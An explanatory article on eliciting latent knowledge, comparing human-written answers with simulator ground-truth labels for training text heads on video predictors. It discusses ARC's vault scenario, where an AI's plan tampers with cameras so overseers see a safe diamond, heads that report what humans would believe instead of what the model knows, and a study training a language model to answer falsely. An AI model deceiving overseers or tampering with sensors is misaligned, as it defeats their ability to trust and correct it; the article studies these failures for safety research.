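# Training language interfaces on simulator ground truth rather than human descriptions

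## Predictors, text heads and the source of the training answers

A predictor is a machine-learning model that forecasts observations, such as the next frames of a video or the next readings of a sensor. To forecast well, it has to form some internal description of the situation, which can contain facts that a person looking at the same footage would miss. The predictor produces no text, so a text head takes its internal state and a question, and returns an answer in words. Training the head requires many questions with answers attached. If people write the answers after watching the footage, the head may learn to repeat what people would believe. A simulator can instead supply the answers from its own record of the scene, so that copying a person's mistake no longer earns a good score.

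V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, is a convenient example of a predictor. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video without any captions. The procedure cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and drops some of them. An encoder network turns the remaining blocks into vectors of numbers, and a second network guesses the vectors that belong in the gaps. Training reduces the quantity

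‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the video to be recovered, E is the encoder, P is the second network, Δ marks the positions of the gaps, and E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that provides the target. Because the target is a vector and not a patch of pixels, the model can neglect the exact place of every leaf on a tree and concentrate on what it can forecast, such as the path of a moving object. Meta's paper reserves the word "predictor" for P; in the wider sense defined above, the predictor is the whole model.

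To get answers in words, Assran and colleagues joined the encoder to a large language model, which serves as the text head, and trained the combination on captions and question–answer pairs. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the total as 88.5 million samples. The combined system did well for its size, scoring 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a benchmark of questions about videos. Such a score doesn't measure how much of the encoder's information the text head uses.

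### The guarded diamond

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems under control, published a report on this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a vault full of sensors and actuators, with a diamond inside. A predictor takes the camera feed so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The forecast video shows a diamond on its pedestal in all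 of these cases.

Suppose the predictor produced that video because it had computed that the diamond would be swapped for a fake. Its internal state then represents the swap somewhere, although the video doesn't show it. Someone asks the text head (which ARC calls a "reporter") whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The predictor's internal state supports the answer "no", but anyone who watches the video will think the answer is "yes".

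The scenario stipulates that the predictor has worked out the swap, but a real one might not have. A model that predicted only that still objects stay where they are would forecast the same picture without representing any theft. Evidence is mixed on how well current video models represent things out of view. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reported that an earlier V-JEPA model made larger prediction errors on clips that break physical rules, including the rule that objects continue to exist when hidden, than on matched clips that obey them. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) rendered scenes in which a box closes over a ball. Using the output of V-JEPA 2's encoder, a simple classifier could identify what the box contained with accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00 for the 3.5 seconds after it closed. Using the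 output of the second network, which fills gaps, the same kind of classifier found the ball in 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed, and in none after that. Another 3,000 training steps on synthetic containers largely fixed the problem in such scenes, so it is not a fixed limit of the design. Still, a text head can only translate information that is present in the predictor at the point where the head is attached.

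In practice, saying that a predictor "holds" a fact, or has worked it out, means that some readout of a stated power can recover the fact from the predictor's internal state. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers) to three video generators. In the best of them, the probes told physically possible clips from impossible ones about 81% of the time, even though such generators often produce videos that break the same laws. The same probes did no better than chance on the compressed video that enters the network, and the paper concludes that the network builds the signal itself. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) is more cautious. In the generator Wan 2.1, linear probes miss information about plausibility in the compressed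 video that becomes readable after one fixed nonlinear step, which suggests that the choice of probe explains part of the difference between the compressed video and the network's internal state. Ghorbani argues that such comparisons measure how easily a readout extracts a fact, not whether a model conceals anything.

### Two heads that fit the same answers

Christiano and colleagues describe two heads that training might produce. For simplicity, they model both the predictor and a person's understanding as Bayes nets, which are sets of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. The two nets have different variables. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

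The direct translator maps the predictor's variables to the concepts a person uses. Suppose the predictor has a variable recording what is at each point in the room, while a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points where the predictor places the diamond, checks which of the person's categories they fall under, and answers from that. If the predictor places the diamond in a robber's pack, the direct translator reports the theft, even if a convincing video shows the diamond still in the vault.

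The human simulator infers what a person would conclude from the actions and the forecast video, and gives that as its answer. It is one kind of self-reasoning head, which infers answers from the observations alone and ignores anything else the predictor has worked out. When the fake is convincing, it answers that the diamond is safe. Work on language models now uses the same pair of terms, for example *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

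When human describers who see only the observations write the training answers, the label for observations o and question q is the describer's answer, h(o, q). The ideal human simulator outputs exactly h(o, q), so its loss is zero on every example, whatever happened in the vault. The direct translator outputs the answer the predictor has inferred. It matches the label when the predictor and describer agree, and it incurs a loss whenever the describer is wrong and the predictor is right.

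Training only on easy cases does not rule out the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this approach in which a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is blatant, and people are confident of every answer. If all the answers are correct and the predictor also gets these cases right, both heads fit the data perfectly, and the outcome depends on which one gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, finds more easily. If even one answer is wrong, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the error.

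Christiano and colleagues think occasional errors are manageable, though this is disputed. Describers can decline to answer when unsure, an AI critic can point out what they may have overlooked, and training can penalize only answers that a person finds clearly worse than an alternative. Christiano and colleagues think that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest head, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. They worry more about the tie in scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay on the subject they discuss, is more concerned about the labels. He argues that for a sufficiently powerful learner, the best fit to a set of human answers will always involve modelling the human who gave them. On either view, the direct translator never gets the better score when the answers come from people who saw only the video.

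### What human descriptions leave out

The swapped diamond is hypothetical, but people's descriptions do differ from the actual scenes, and researchers who study image captions have measured the difference for years. The best-documented difference is omission, because people leave out what seems obvious or unimportant, a habit known as reporting bias.

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared captions with separate object labels for 73 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Captions mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. They also left out typical properties, such as the yellow of bananas, though they mentioned that a scooter was yellow. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues, 2015) counted an average of 8.04 main objects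 per picture in a different set of 500 densely labelled photographs, of which a caption mentioned 2.7.

Misra and colleagues also wrote down what a classifier learns from such captions. For a given concept, let z be 1 if it is present in the image I and 0 if it is absent. The probability that a caption mentions it is

h(mention | I) = Σ_z r(mention | z, I) · v(z | I)

where v is the probability that the thing is there (or not) and r is the probability that a person would mention it in that case. Ordinary training on captions fits h, and so yields a classifier that mimics the annotators. Someone who wants to know what is in the picture needs v. By modelling the two factors separately, Misra and colleagues recovered a better estimate of v from captions alone. That was possible because people's omissions follow patterns that a model can learn, and because the missing objects were visible in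 the image all along.

The habit persists in larger collections. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that usable spatial language, such as "left of" or "under", occurs in about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web collection of some two billion images. It also reports a controlled test in which people captioned the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original wording, 2 captions in 100 contained a real negation ("there is no…") and 2 contained a relation in time. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52 and 44. Part of the difference in time relations arose because COCO's instructions told annotators not to describe what might have happened before or after. Still, people evidently can supply most of this information but do not volunteer it.

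People describing a scene also add things that are not in it. *NOBODY Was There* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026) found that 12.5% of human captions of scenes without people mention a person. The instructions asked for a best guess about what might be happening, so some of these mentions are reasonable inferences from a laid table or an open laptop. The rate was 48.8% for captions from 22 open vision-language models.

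Omissions and errors in human descriptions need different remedies. Someone who would never write that bananas are yellow will say so if asked, so better questions fix much of the reporting bias, but they don't help when the describer has been shown a convincing fake.

A text head can fail to use information available from its encoder because its training answers hardly ever depend on that information. Kim and colleagues gave a V-JEPA model 540 test items about the relative speed of footage, each with three possible answers. A linear probe on the frozen encoder got 86.7% right. A language model attached to the same encoder and trained on the usual captions and question–answer pairs got 33.7%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They then added training examples in which a program had altered public videos, such as by reversing them or changing their speed, so that the alteration determined the answer.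 These examples made up about 6% of the training data, and accuracy on the speed items rose to 92.8%. People can see speed, so the experiment does not test facts hidden from human observers.

### Answers from the simulator's record

In that experiment the answer was certain because a program had made the change. A simulator offers the same certainty about a whole scene. To render a video, the software has to store where each object is, which object is which, what touches what, and what is inside a closed box. This record is called the privileged state because the predictor receives only the rendered frames. A second program can read the record and write the answer to a question, which is called a true-state label. The method already works at scale. *SIMS-V* (Brown, Ray and colleagues, 2025) used it to produce more than 200,000 question–answer pairs about simulated rooms, from records that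 cover objects outside the camera's view.

If the diamond is swapped in a simulated vault, the simulator records the swap even when the camera can't show it. The correct label for "Is the diamond still there?" is then "no", and a head that answers as a viewer would is wrong. Christiano and colleagues wrote that ground-truth labels on cases that fool the viewer would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. They doubted that this would be enough, because a head might reach the right answers by reasoning more carefully than any viewer, without relying on the predictor.

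Whether true-state labels produce a direct translator is thus an open question that experiments can address. A harder question is what a text head trained on simulated scenes would output when asked about facts that no simulator contains. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an attack on the vault that exploits a property of transistors which people do not understand. Nobody could have written that property into the simulator, so no program could look up the answer.

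## What true-state labels reward, with a worked example

Christiano and colleagues expect ground-truth labels to favour the direct translator over the human simulator on scenes that would fool a viewer. The size of the advantage depends on how often scenes fool a viewer and how much the predictor infers that the viewer misses. A small calculation shows both effects.

### Log loss on the swapped diamond

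Language models usually train on log loss. The head assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss on one question is

L = −ln p(label)

where p(label) is the probability it gave to the answer in the training data. The unit is the nat. A head that gave the label probability 1 loses nothing, a head that gave it 0.5 loses 0.69 nats, and a head that gave it 0.01 loses 4.6. If the head ruled the label out altogether, the loss is infinite. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a head gets the lowest average loss by giving each answer the probability with which it actually occurs. If the diamond is missing in 10% of the scenes that look alike to a head, the head does best by giving "missing" a probability of 10% in all of them.

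Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief swaps the diamond in a simulated vault for a fake in 10% of scenes, and every video looks normal. The predictor's internal state contains a signal, a feature that a head can read, which is active in 90% of scenes with a swap and 2% of scenes without one. In 1,000 scenes, the signal is active in 90 of the 100 with a swap and 18 of the 900 without one. A swap has therefore taken place in 90 of the 108 scenes where the signal is active, or 83%, and in 10 of the other 892, or 1.1%. A calibrated translator reads the signal and gives these two probabilities.

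Human describers who watch the videos write "present" every time. The human simulator gives "present" probability 1, and its loss is zero. The translator gives "present" only 17% in the 108 scenes with an active signal, which costs 1.79 nats each time, and 98.9% in the others, which costs 0.011. Its average loss is

0.108 × 1.79 + 0.892 × 0.011 ≈ 0.20.

Training on these labels therefore pushes the head away from the predictor's signal. A better signal makes this worse. A translator with a perfect signal would assign zero probability to "present" in every swapped scene, so its loss on each of those labels would be infinite.

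With true-state labels, the answer for the 100 swaps is "absent". The human simulator, certain of "present", now has an infinite loss. If it hedged and gave "present" 99%, it would still lose 0.47 nats per scene. A head that has only what a viewer can see does best by giving a swap 10% in every scene, for a loss of

−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.33.

Write H(p) for −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the average loss of a head that correctly gives an event probability p. The translator's loss is then

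0.108 × H(0.833) + 0.892 × H(0.011) ≈ 0.108 × 0.451 + 0.892 × 0.061 ≈ 0.10.

| Head | Probability it gives to a swap | Loss with human labels | Loss with true-state labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0% in every scene | 0 | infinite |
| Head that gives the overall swap rate | 10% in every scene | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Calibrated translator | 83% if the signal is active, 1.1% if not | 0.20 | 0.10 |

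The change of labels reverses the order of the human simulator and the translator. The translator's lead over the best viewer-only head, about 0.22 nats, has a general form. If Y is the fact in question, S the predictor's signal and O what a viewer sees, the lead equals

I(Y; S | O),

the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the signal tells about the fact once the observations are known. It is never negative, and it is zero when the predictor has worked out nothing that a viewer lacks. It also shrinks when deceptive scenes are rare. With one swap in 1,000 scenes and the same signal, the lead falls to about 0.003 nats, roughly a seventieth of its former size. A simulator that mostly produces uneventful scenes gives training little reason to prefer the translator.

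The labels also have to match what happened, because rewarding a head for telling scenes apart is not enough. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reviews proposals submitted after the 2021 report and notes that only the direct translator can tell a safe diamond from a stolen one when the video is identical. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding heads whose answers vary with the predictor's state, without using more labels. ARC's counterexample is a head that uses the state as a source of random numbers and picks some world that fits the video. True-state labels penalize this head because its random choices often don't match what happened. In the example, a head that gives 83% in a random 108 scenes out of 1,000 and 1.1% in the rest loses about 0.59 nats per scene, much more than the head that gives 10% throughout.

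### When true labels and human labels agree

If no scene in the training set fools a viewer, true-state labels are as ambiguous as correct human answers to easy questions.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this ambiguity in language models. In the paper's game, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite value. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same, so a linear probe fitted only to those trials cannot distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

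The main test used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. The probe fitted to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random trial where the bit is 1 above a random trial where it is 0, so 0.5 is guessing and 0.006 is an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe fitted to both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same held-out activity.

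Aliased labels do not always produce the reversed reading. Jayabahu trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same task, with different step and batch sizes. The ally-only probe scored 0.056 on one and 0.815 on the other. The second version had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Checking the probes on ally trials did not reveal the problem either. In a further test with prompted Llama models, two probes got every held-out ally trial right, then scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

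These results support including scenes where the two answers differ, but they don't establish how much that difference alone helps. The probe fitted to both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit directly, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the input. A predictor has to infer a swap, which is harder. In the versions of the game where the model had to infer the bit, no model Jayabahu tested deceived reliably.

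### Heads that find the swap themselves

The worked example compared the translator with a head limited to what a viewer can see, but training doesn't impose that limit. The predictor receives the full list of commands to the vault's actuators, and a head attached to it may be able to recover that list. Suppose that every way of swapping the diamond in the simulator tends to leave a trace in the commands, such as an unusual run of them to one robotic arm. A network can learn to spot this pattern even though no person could follow the commands. If the head, like the translator, catches 90% of swaps and gives false alarms in 2% of other scenes, it assigns the same probabilities and has the same loss of 0.10 nats, without using anything the predictor has inferred.

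The two heads give different answers on a kind of swap that the simulator never contained. If the new method leaves no familiar trace among the commands, the self-reasoning head gives a swap a probability of 1.1%, and its loss on each such miss would be 4.5 nats if anyone could supply the label. The translator still gives 83% whenever the predictor's signal is active. For this to happen, the predictor must have learned enough, perhaps from far more footage than the labelled scenes, to work out the new swap. It must also represent the new swap with the same signal as the old ones, or at least in a form that the translator has learned to read. A predictor trained only on the same simulator may meet neither condition, and then both heads fail.

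Training can also produce a head that combines the detector with the predictor's signal. If the two make mistakes independently, the combined head's loss is only about 0.04 nats per scene, less than half that of either source alone. The head with the lowest loss would then partly translate the predictor's signal and partly do its own reasoning. On a new kind of swap, where the signal is active but the detector is not, its behavior depends on how it weighs the two.

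Simon Skade's essay *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats self-reasoning as the underlying problem in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Skade thinks people misplace the difficulty when they describe the human simulator, as they often do, as a head whose goal is to please its audience rather than to be honest. A model trained directly on questions and perfect human answers, with no predictor, would probably learn to work out the answers, because predicting what people think would add a step without making the reasoning simpler. It would still fail on questions much harder than those in training, since nothing had taught it how to solve them.

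On this account, the predictor supplies ability. It learns from sensor data, so what it can work out isn't limited by what people can label, and a head that reads the predictor can draw on that ability. But a large predictor may use concepts quite unlike ours, and translating them could be more complicated than answering the training questions from scratch. The trainer therefore needs a head structured to look things up in the predictor, because a head without that structure couldn't answer even if it had the right goal.

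Skade's argument assumes that people could work out each training answer themselves. In an aside, Skade allows that if people had only observed the answers, the model might learn more impressive abilities and generalize them further. True-state labels are observed answers of this kind, because the simulator records outcomes that no viewer could have inferred. They can therefore train a self-reasoning head to do better than any viewer at the simulator's tasks. This is useful, but it also makes the head harder to distinguish from a translator. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a similar problem in language models, where heads meant to describe another model's internal activity could, on some tasks, answer from that model's input alone. Later tests can try to distinguish the two kinds of head by changing what each can read.

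### The operator and the author of the simulator

Christiano and colleagues met the same difficulty in a proposal that did not involve a simulator. A trusted operator runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the training answers. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who watches the video and the commands thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. The operator knows this is wrong and writes the correct label, so a head that imitates the observer loses points.

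Their counterexample is a head that does inference with human concepts, but better than the observer does. It checks for all 100 weaknesses, including number 9, and reports the tampering. Perfect inference would take too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues suppose only that the head does it as well as it can. It then makes mistakes only where the predictor also failed to detect the operator's trick. The direct translator is wrong in those cases too, so no training example gives it an advantage.

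An attack like the one on transistors would be different. The operator could never have planned it, so nothing in training taught the head to recognize it. Christiano and colleagues add that a head that had learned to predict the operator's answers might model an operator who stumbled on the attack by chance and was as surprised as the observer.

A simulator's author is in much the same position as this operator. The author has to decide which ways of swapping a diamond the program contains and which variables it records. A head that learns to check for each of those methods can match the labels without using the predictor. The simulator has one advantage over a human operator, because it also records consequences that nobody planned. If a fake rolls off the pedestal and stops behind a pillar, the program records its position even though the author never thought of that outcome. So the labels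 can cover events the author didn't imagine, but only those involving the kinds of object and event that the author wrote into the program.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes another arrangement that comes close to a simulator's record. The trainer installs extra cameras or microphones whose readings the predictor is not asked to forecast. People see these readings before they write the answers, and may notice tampering that the ordinary camera missed. The head could still fail by learning to predict all the readings, including the hidden ones, and then inferring what a person would conclude from them. That need not take much more computation than simulating a person who sees one camera, and the predictor may be able to easily deduce where the extra sensors are.

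A simulator's record is like a sensor on every object, and a head might similarly learn to predict what the record contains. Inside the simulator, predicting the record is the same as predicting the facts. A real vault has no record, so a prediction of what the record would contain is a good guide only as long as the record would have an entry for everything important that happens.

### What perfect feedback can guarantee

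Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world, the question, the answer and the reward as variables in a causal diagram. The evaluator, which can be a person or a mechanism, rewards whichever answer it considers most likely. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator would consider right. It is called a human simulator when the evaluator is a person.

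They prove two results, which correspond roughly to the two sources of labels in the worked example. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, as human describers do when every swap fools them, then every system that does as well as possible on the reward under any change in conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, an evaluation simulator is possible but no longer certain. True-state labels fall under this second result, so they don't guarantee success. Even the program that reads the simulator's record would give a wrong answer about an attack that the record has no variable for, and the same problem arises wherever no true-state label can be written.

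The second result applies to training procedures that are indifferent between all systems that do equally well on the training data, but gradient descent finds some of these systems more easily than others. It could favour the translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, or a detector that is simple to learn. Neither the theorem nor the labels determine which. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone would not solve the problem, and that the loss would probably need a term that depends on the head's internal structure as well as its answers. It was considering the worst case, in which the predictor's concepts are arbitrarily far from ours and translation is arbitrarily difficult. For an ordinary video model and questions about where an object is, translation could be easier to learn.

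Friedl and colleagues also explain why a proper scoring rule does not close the gap. Such a rule makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster who expects to be scored, but a head is trained so that people can later ask it questions whose answers nobody can check or score. Log loss determines which answers are best on the training scenes. The head's behaviour elsewhere depends on what it learned in order to produce those answers.

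### The truth and the predictor's belief

True-state labels record the facts of the scene, not what the predictor believed about it. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the speaker considers most likely. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who repeats one of their rare mistakes is honest but not truthful. If a video review later checks every call and the referee is rewarded for each correct one, the best policy is still to report an honest best guess.

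Rewarding the truth may not be a sound way to obtain the predictor's beliefs, because the text head is a separate component and training brings out the head's best guess. In the vault example, the head is like a referee, the predictor is like a linesman, and the simulator supplies the video review. A referee rewarded for correct calls has no reason to pass on the linesman's opinion unchanged. If one linesman always raises the flag too late, the referee learns to allow for it.

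Suppose the predictor assigns a 50% chance to a swap when the signal is active, and weights its forecasts of later frames accordingly. A head that faithfully reports this gives 50% in the 108 scenes where the signal is active, and its loss is about 0.13 nats per scene if its other answers stay the same. A head that has learned from the labels that 83% of such scenes contain a swap has a loss of 0.10, so training favors the head that corrects the predictor.

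The predictor can also be wrong. In 10 of the 1,000 scenes, a swap happens but the signal does not fire. In each of these, a faithful report that the diamond is almost certainly there incurs a loss of about 4.5 nats. Christiano and colleagues accept this penalty in their operator proposal, where a person may think of a trick that also fools the AI. If the head has no information that distinguishes these ten scenes, every other head is penalized too, and the translator keeps its place in the ranking. But if all ten happen in dim light, a head that raises its estimate of a swap in dim light gets a lower loss than one that reports what the predictor has inferred.

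Whether this is a defect depends on what the answers are for. The correction is useful to someone who only wants to know where the diamond is, as long as the predictor keeps making the same errors. But finding out why the system chose a plan, or whether it predicted the theft, requires the predictor's own estimate. The correction also depends on the simulator's particular mix of scenes, so it may be wrong elsewhere.

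The difference between the two shrinks as the predictor improves. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system will have correct best guesses if its observations are enough to determine the answer. Its honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones. The condition on observations is strict, and the predictor in the example doesn't meet it.

True and false labels create the same ambiguity in research on language models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that its probes, trained on plain factual statements, may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Jayabahu likewise treats a perfect probe score as evidence that the information is recoverable, not that the model believes or uses it.

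### The simulator's base rate

Even a head that reads the predictor's signal and nothing else learns more than the signal. It learns the probability of a swap given the signal, and this depends on how often swaps occur in the simulator. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a swap, signal active = (0.90 / 0.02) × odds of a swap beforehand.

The factor in brackets is 45. In the simulator the odds beforehand are 1 to 9, so an active signal raises them to 5 to 1, or 83%, which is what the head gives. Suppose that in the real vault thieves swap the diamond in only 1% of scenes, and the signal is as reliable as before. The odds beforehand are now 1 to 99, and an active signal raises them to 45 to 99, or 31%, but the head still gives 83%. Among 1,000 real scenes, the signal would be active in about 9 of the 10 with a swap and about 20 of the 990 without.

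If the head has to answer in words, the difference can change the answer, because the diamond has most likely gone at 83% but is most likely still there at 31%. The error also removes most of the signal's benefit. At a 1% swap rate, the uncorrected head loses about 0.053 nats per scene, compared with 0.056 for a head that ignores the signal and always gives 1%, and 0.026 for a head that gives the right probabilities.

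A trainer who knows the real rate can correct the head without retraining it. Dividing the head's odds by 11, the ratio of the simulator's odds to the real ones, turns 5 to 1 into 5 to 11, or 31%. The trainer could instead simulate swaps at the real rate from the start, but the translator's lead over a viewer-only head would then fall from 0.22 nats to 0.03, so training would push less strongly toward the translator. It seems better to include many swaps and adjust the odds afterwards.

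The adjustment works only if the signal is active as often in real scenes as in simulated ones, both when there is a swap and when there isn't. It also requires the real swap rate. People can count ordinary events, such as a ball rolling behind a box, but swaps that leave every video looking normal are much harder to count because the people counting would miss them.

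## Turning simulator state into questions and answers

A question generator is a program that reads the privileged state and writes questions with their answers. Its author decides which facts to ask about, how often each answer occurs, and what words such as "behind" mean. Even if the simulator's record is accurate, poor decisions can produce a dataset on which a model can score well by guessing.

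### A question as a program

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) introduced a pattern in *CLEVR* that later generators still follow. They wanted to test whether models can reason about pictures, so they kept the pictures simple. Their software generates a random scene of three to ten objects on a flat surface. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colors. It stores the scene as a graph whose nodes are the objects, with their attributes and positions, and whose edges are spatial relations. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders a picture from the same description.

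Each question is a chain of small functions that the generator runs on the graph. Johnson and colleagues work through "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with a small brown cube, a gray cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The program is

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

and the computer evaluates it from the inside out.

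| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | all three objects |
| 2 | `filter_shape`, cylinder | a set with one member, the gray cylinder |
| 3 | `unique` | the gray cylinder |
| 4 | `relate`, behind | a set with one member, the large brown cube |
| 5 | `filter_shape`, cube | the same set |
| 6 | `unique` | the large brown cube |
| 7 | `query_color` | brown |

The generator catches ill-posed questions with the function `unique`, which raises an error unless its input has exactly one member. If two cubes stood behind the cylinder, "the cube behind the cylinder" would be ambiguous. The generator also rejects degenerate questions, which contain a redundant clue. In a scene with only one cube, for example, the question would not need to mention the cylinder. Some templates have as many as 19 slots, so trying random values would take too long. Instead, the generator fills the slots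 in turn and abandons a combination as soon as the scene rules it out.

A model can sometimes give the correct answer without using everything in the question. Both cubes in the example are brown, so a model could ignore the cylinder and name the color of either cube. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest program that gives the same answer the "effective question", which here is "What color is the cube?" The models they tested made more errors as the effective question got longer, but the length of the full question made no clear difference. Someone training a text head could use the same check to find how little information the head needs to match each label.

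The wording comes from 90 question families, each with one program template and about four sentence templates. Crowd workers supplied some of the phrasings. Within each family, the generator discards questions with overly common answers until the answers are about equally frequent. The dataset has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct.

Every object in CLEVR is at least partly visible, so a patient viewer could answer all the questions. This is fair in a test of visual reasoning, but it means the labels can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

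### Running the physics again

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to video and to events that the viewer does not see. The dataset has 20,000 videos and more than 300,000 questions. The Bullet physics engine simulates objects moving around a tabletop for seven seconds, and the video shows the first five. The simulation record contains every object's path and every entry, exit and collision. The question generator labels each possible answer to "What will happen next?" by checking whether that event occurs in the two seconds that the video leaves out.

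Other questions are about what would happen if an object were removed, and answering them requires running the simulator again without that object. *PhysMind* (2026), which tests a newer system on CLEVRER, notes that deleting an event from the original run's list is not enough. If a sphere knocks a cube off course, then without the sphere the cube keeps going and may hit a cylinder that it never touched in the video.

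For questions about causes, Yi and colleagues instead use a rule that treats the previous event involving the same object as the cause, and everything earlier in the chain as "responsible" too. This rule can give a different answer from a second run. If the sphere only grazes the cube, which was already heading for the cylinder, the rule makes that collision responsible for the cube's collision with the cylinder, although the cube would have hit the cylinder anyway. Both labels follow from an exact record, but they conflict because "responsible for" has more than one meaning.

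*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to furnished rooms. A model receives one picture and a description of a move, such as an object sliding half a meter to the left, and answers a question about the scene after the move. Its simulated part has 420,000 training questions from about 10,000 computer-generated houses.

Random moves rarely produce useful outcomes, such as one object hiding another, so the FlowBench program plans its moves. To make a plant hide a phone, it draws a line from the camera to the phone and aims to put the plant on that line, about 12 cm in front of the phone. The simulator then attempts the move, which can fail or stop short if something is in the way. Afterwards the program measures how much of the phone the plant covers, and the answer is "yes" if it covers at least 30%.

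The label comes from this measurement, "never from the planner's intent". If a table stopped the plant short, a label taken from the plan would look like ground truth but be false. Likewise, in the vault example, if a simulated thief drops the diamond on the way out, the label should record where the diamond landed, even if the script is named "theft".

FlowBench also shows how people's answers to such questions would differ from computed ones. Liu and colleagues tested twelve people on a second set of questions, with answers computed from measured positions in robot videos. The participants were right 84% of the time when the move left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer. When the move changed which of two objects was nearer to the camera, every wrong answer matched the picture before the move. Liu and colleagues rechecked every question that two participants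 both missed, and the computed label was right each time. A head trained on these people's answers could have learned to answer as if nothing had moved.

Writing simulated scenes is slow, so in *Text2Sim*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a team of language-model agents to do it. Given a text request, such as to pull a tablecloth slowly from under a laid table, the agents write a program for the physics engine Genesis, run it, inspect the results and fix the program. The output includes a video and a record of trajectories and contacts. Xiong and colleagues suggest generating questions from these records, and rerunning scenes with one parameter changed to get matched pairs. They advise keeping all variants of a scene together in either the training or the test data, so that the test data doesn't contain near-copies of training scenes. They plan to release 141 cases, far fewer than CLEVR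 has, but these include cloth and soft bodies.

When a language model writes the simulation, the record may give correct positions even if the code misrepresents what caused them. One test request was for a strong force dragging a soft dolphin through a narrow tube. A competing system, Code2Worlds, produced a clear video of the dolphin passing through, but its code specified most of the movement and deformation directly instead of computing them from forces. It scored 69.7 out of 100 for appearance and 39.9 for physics. A question generator could read the dolphin's position from that record, but it could not use the program to find out what a weaker pull would have done. Text2Sim has a separate agent that checks the code and records for faults of this kind.

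### Choosing which facts to ask about

A simulator's record doesn't distinguish between facts that the input shows, facts that can be inferred from it, and facts that leave no trace in it. A ball on a table is visible. If the ball rolls into a box and the lid closes, a viewer can infer where it is. But if the ball was in the box before the video started and never affects anything, the viewer can't know it is there.

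Training on labels for the last kind of fact teaches the head to guess. If 70% of the closed boxes in the simulator contain a ball, a head that has to answer in words will say "yes" every time it is asked whether a closed box contains one. If "it is impossible to tell" is never the label, nothing in training teaches the head to give that answer.

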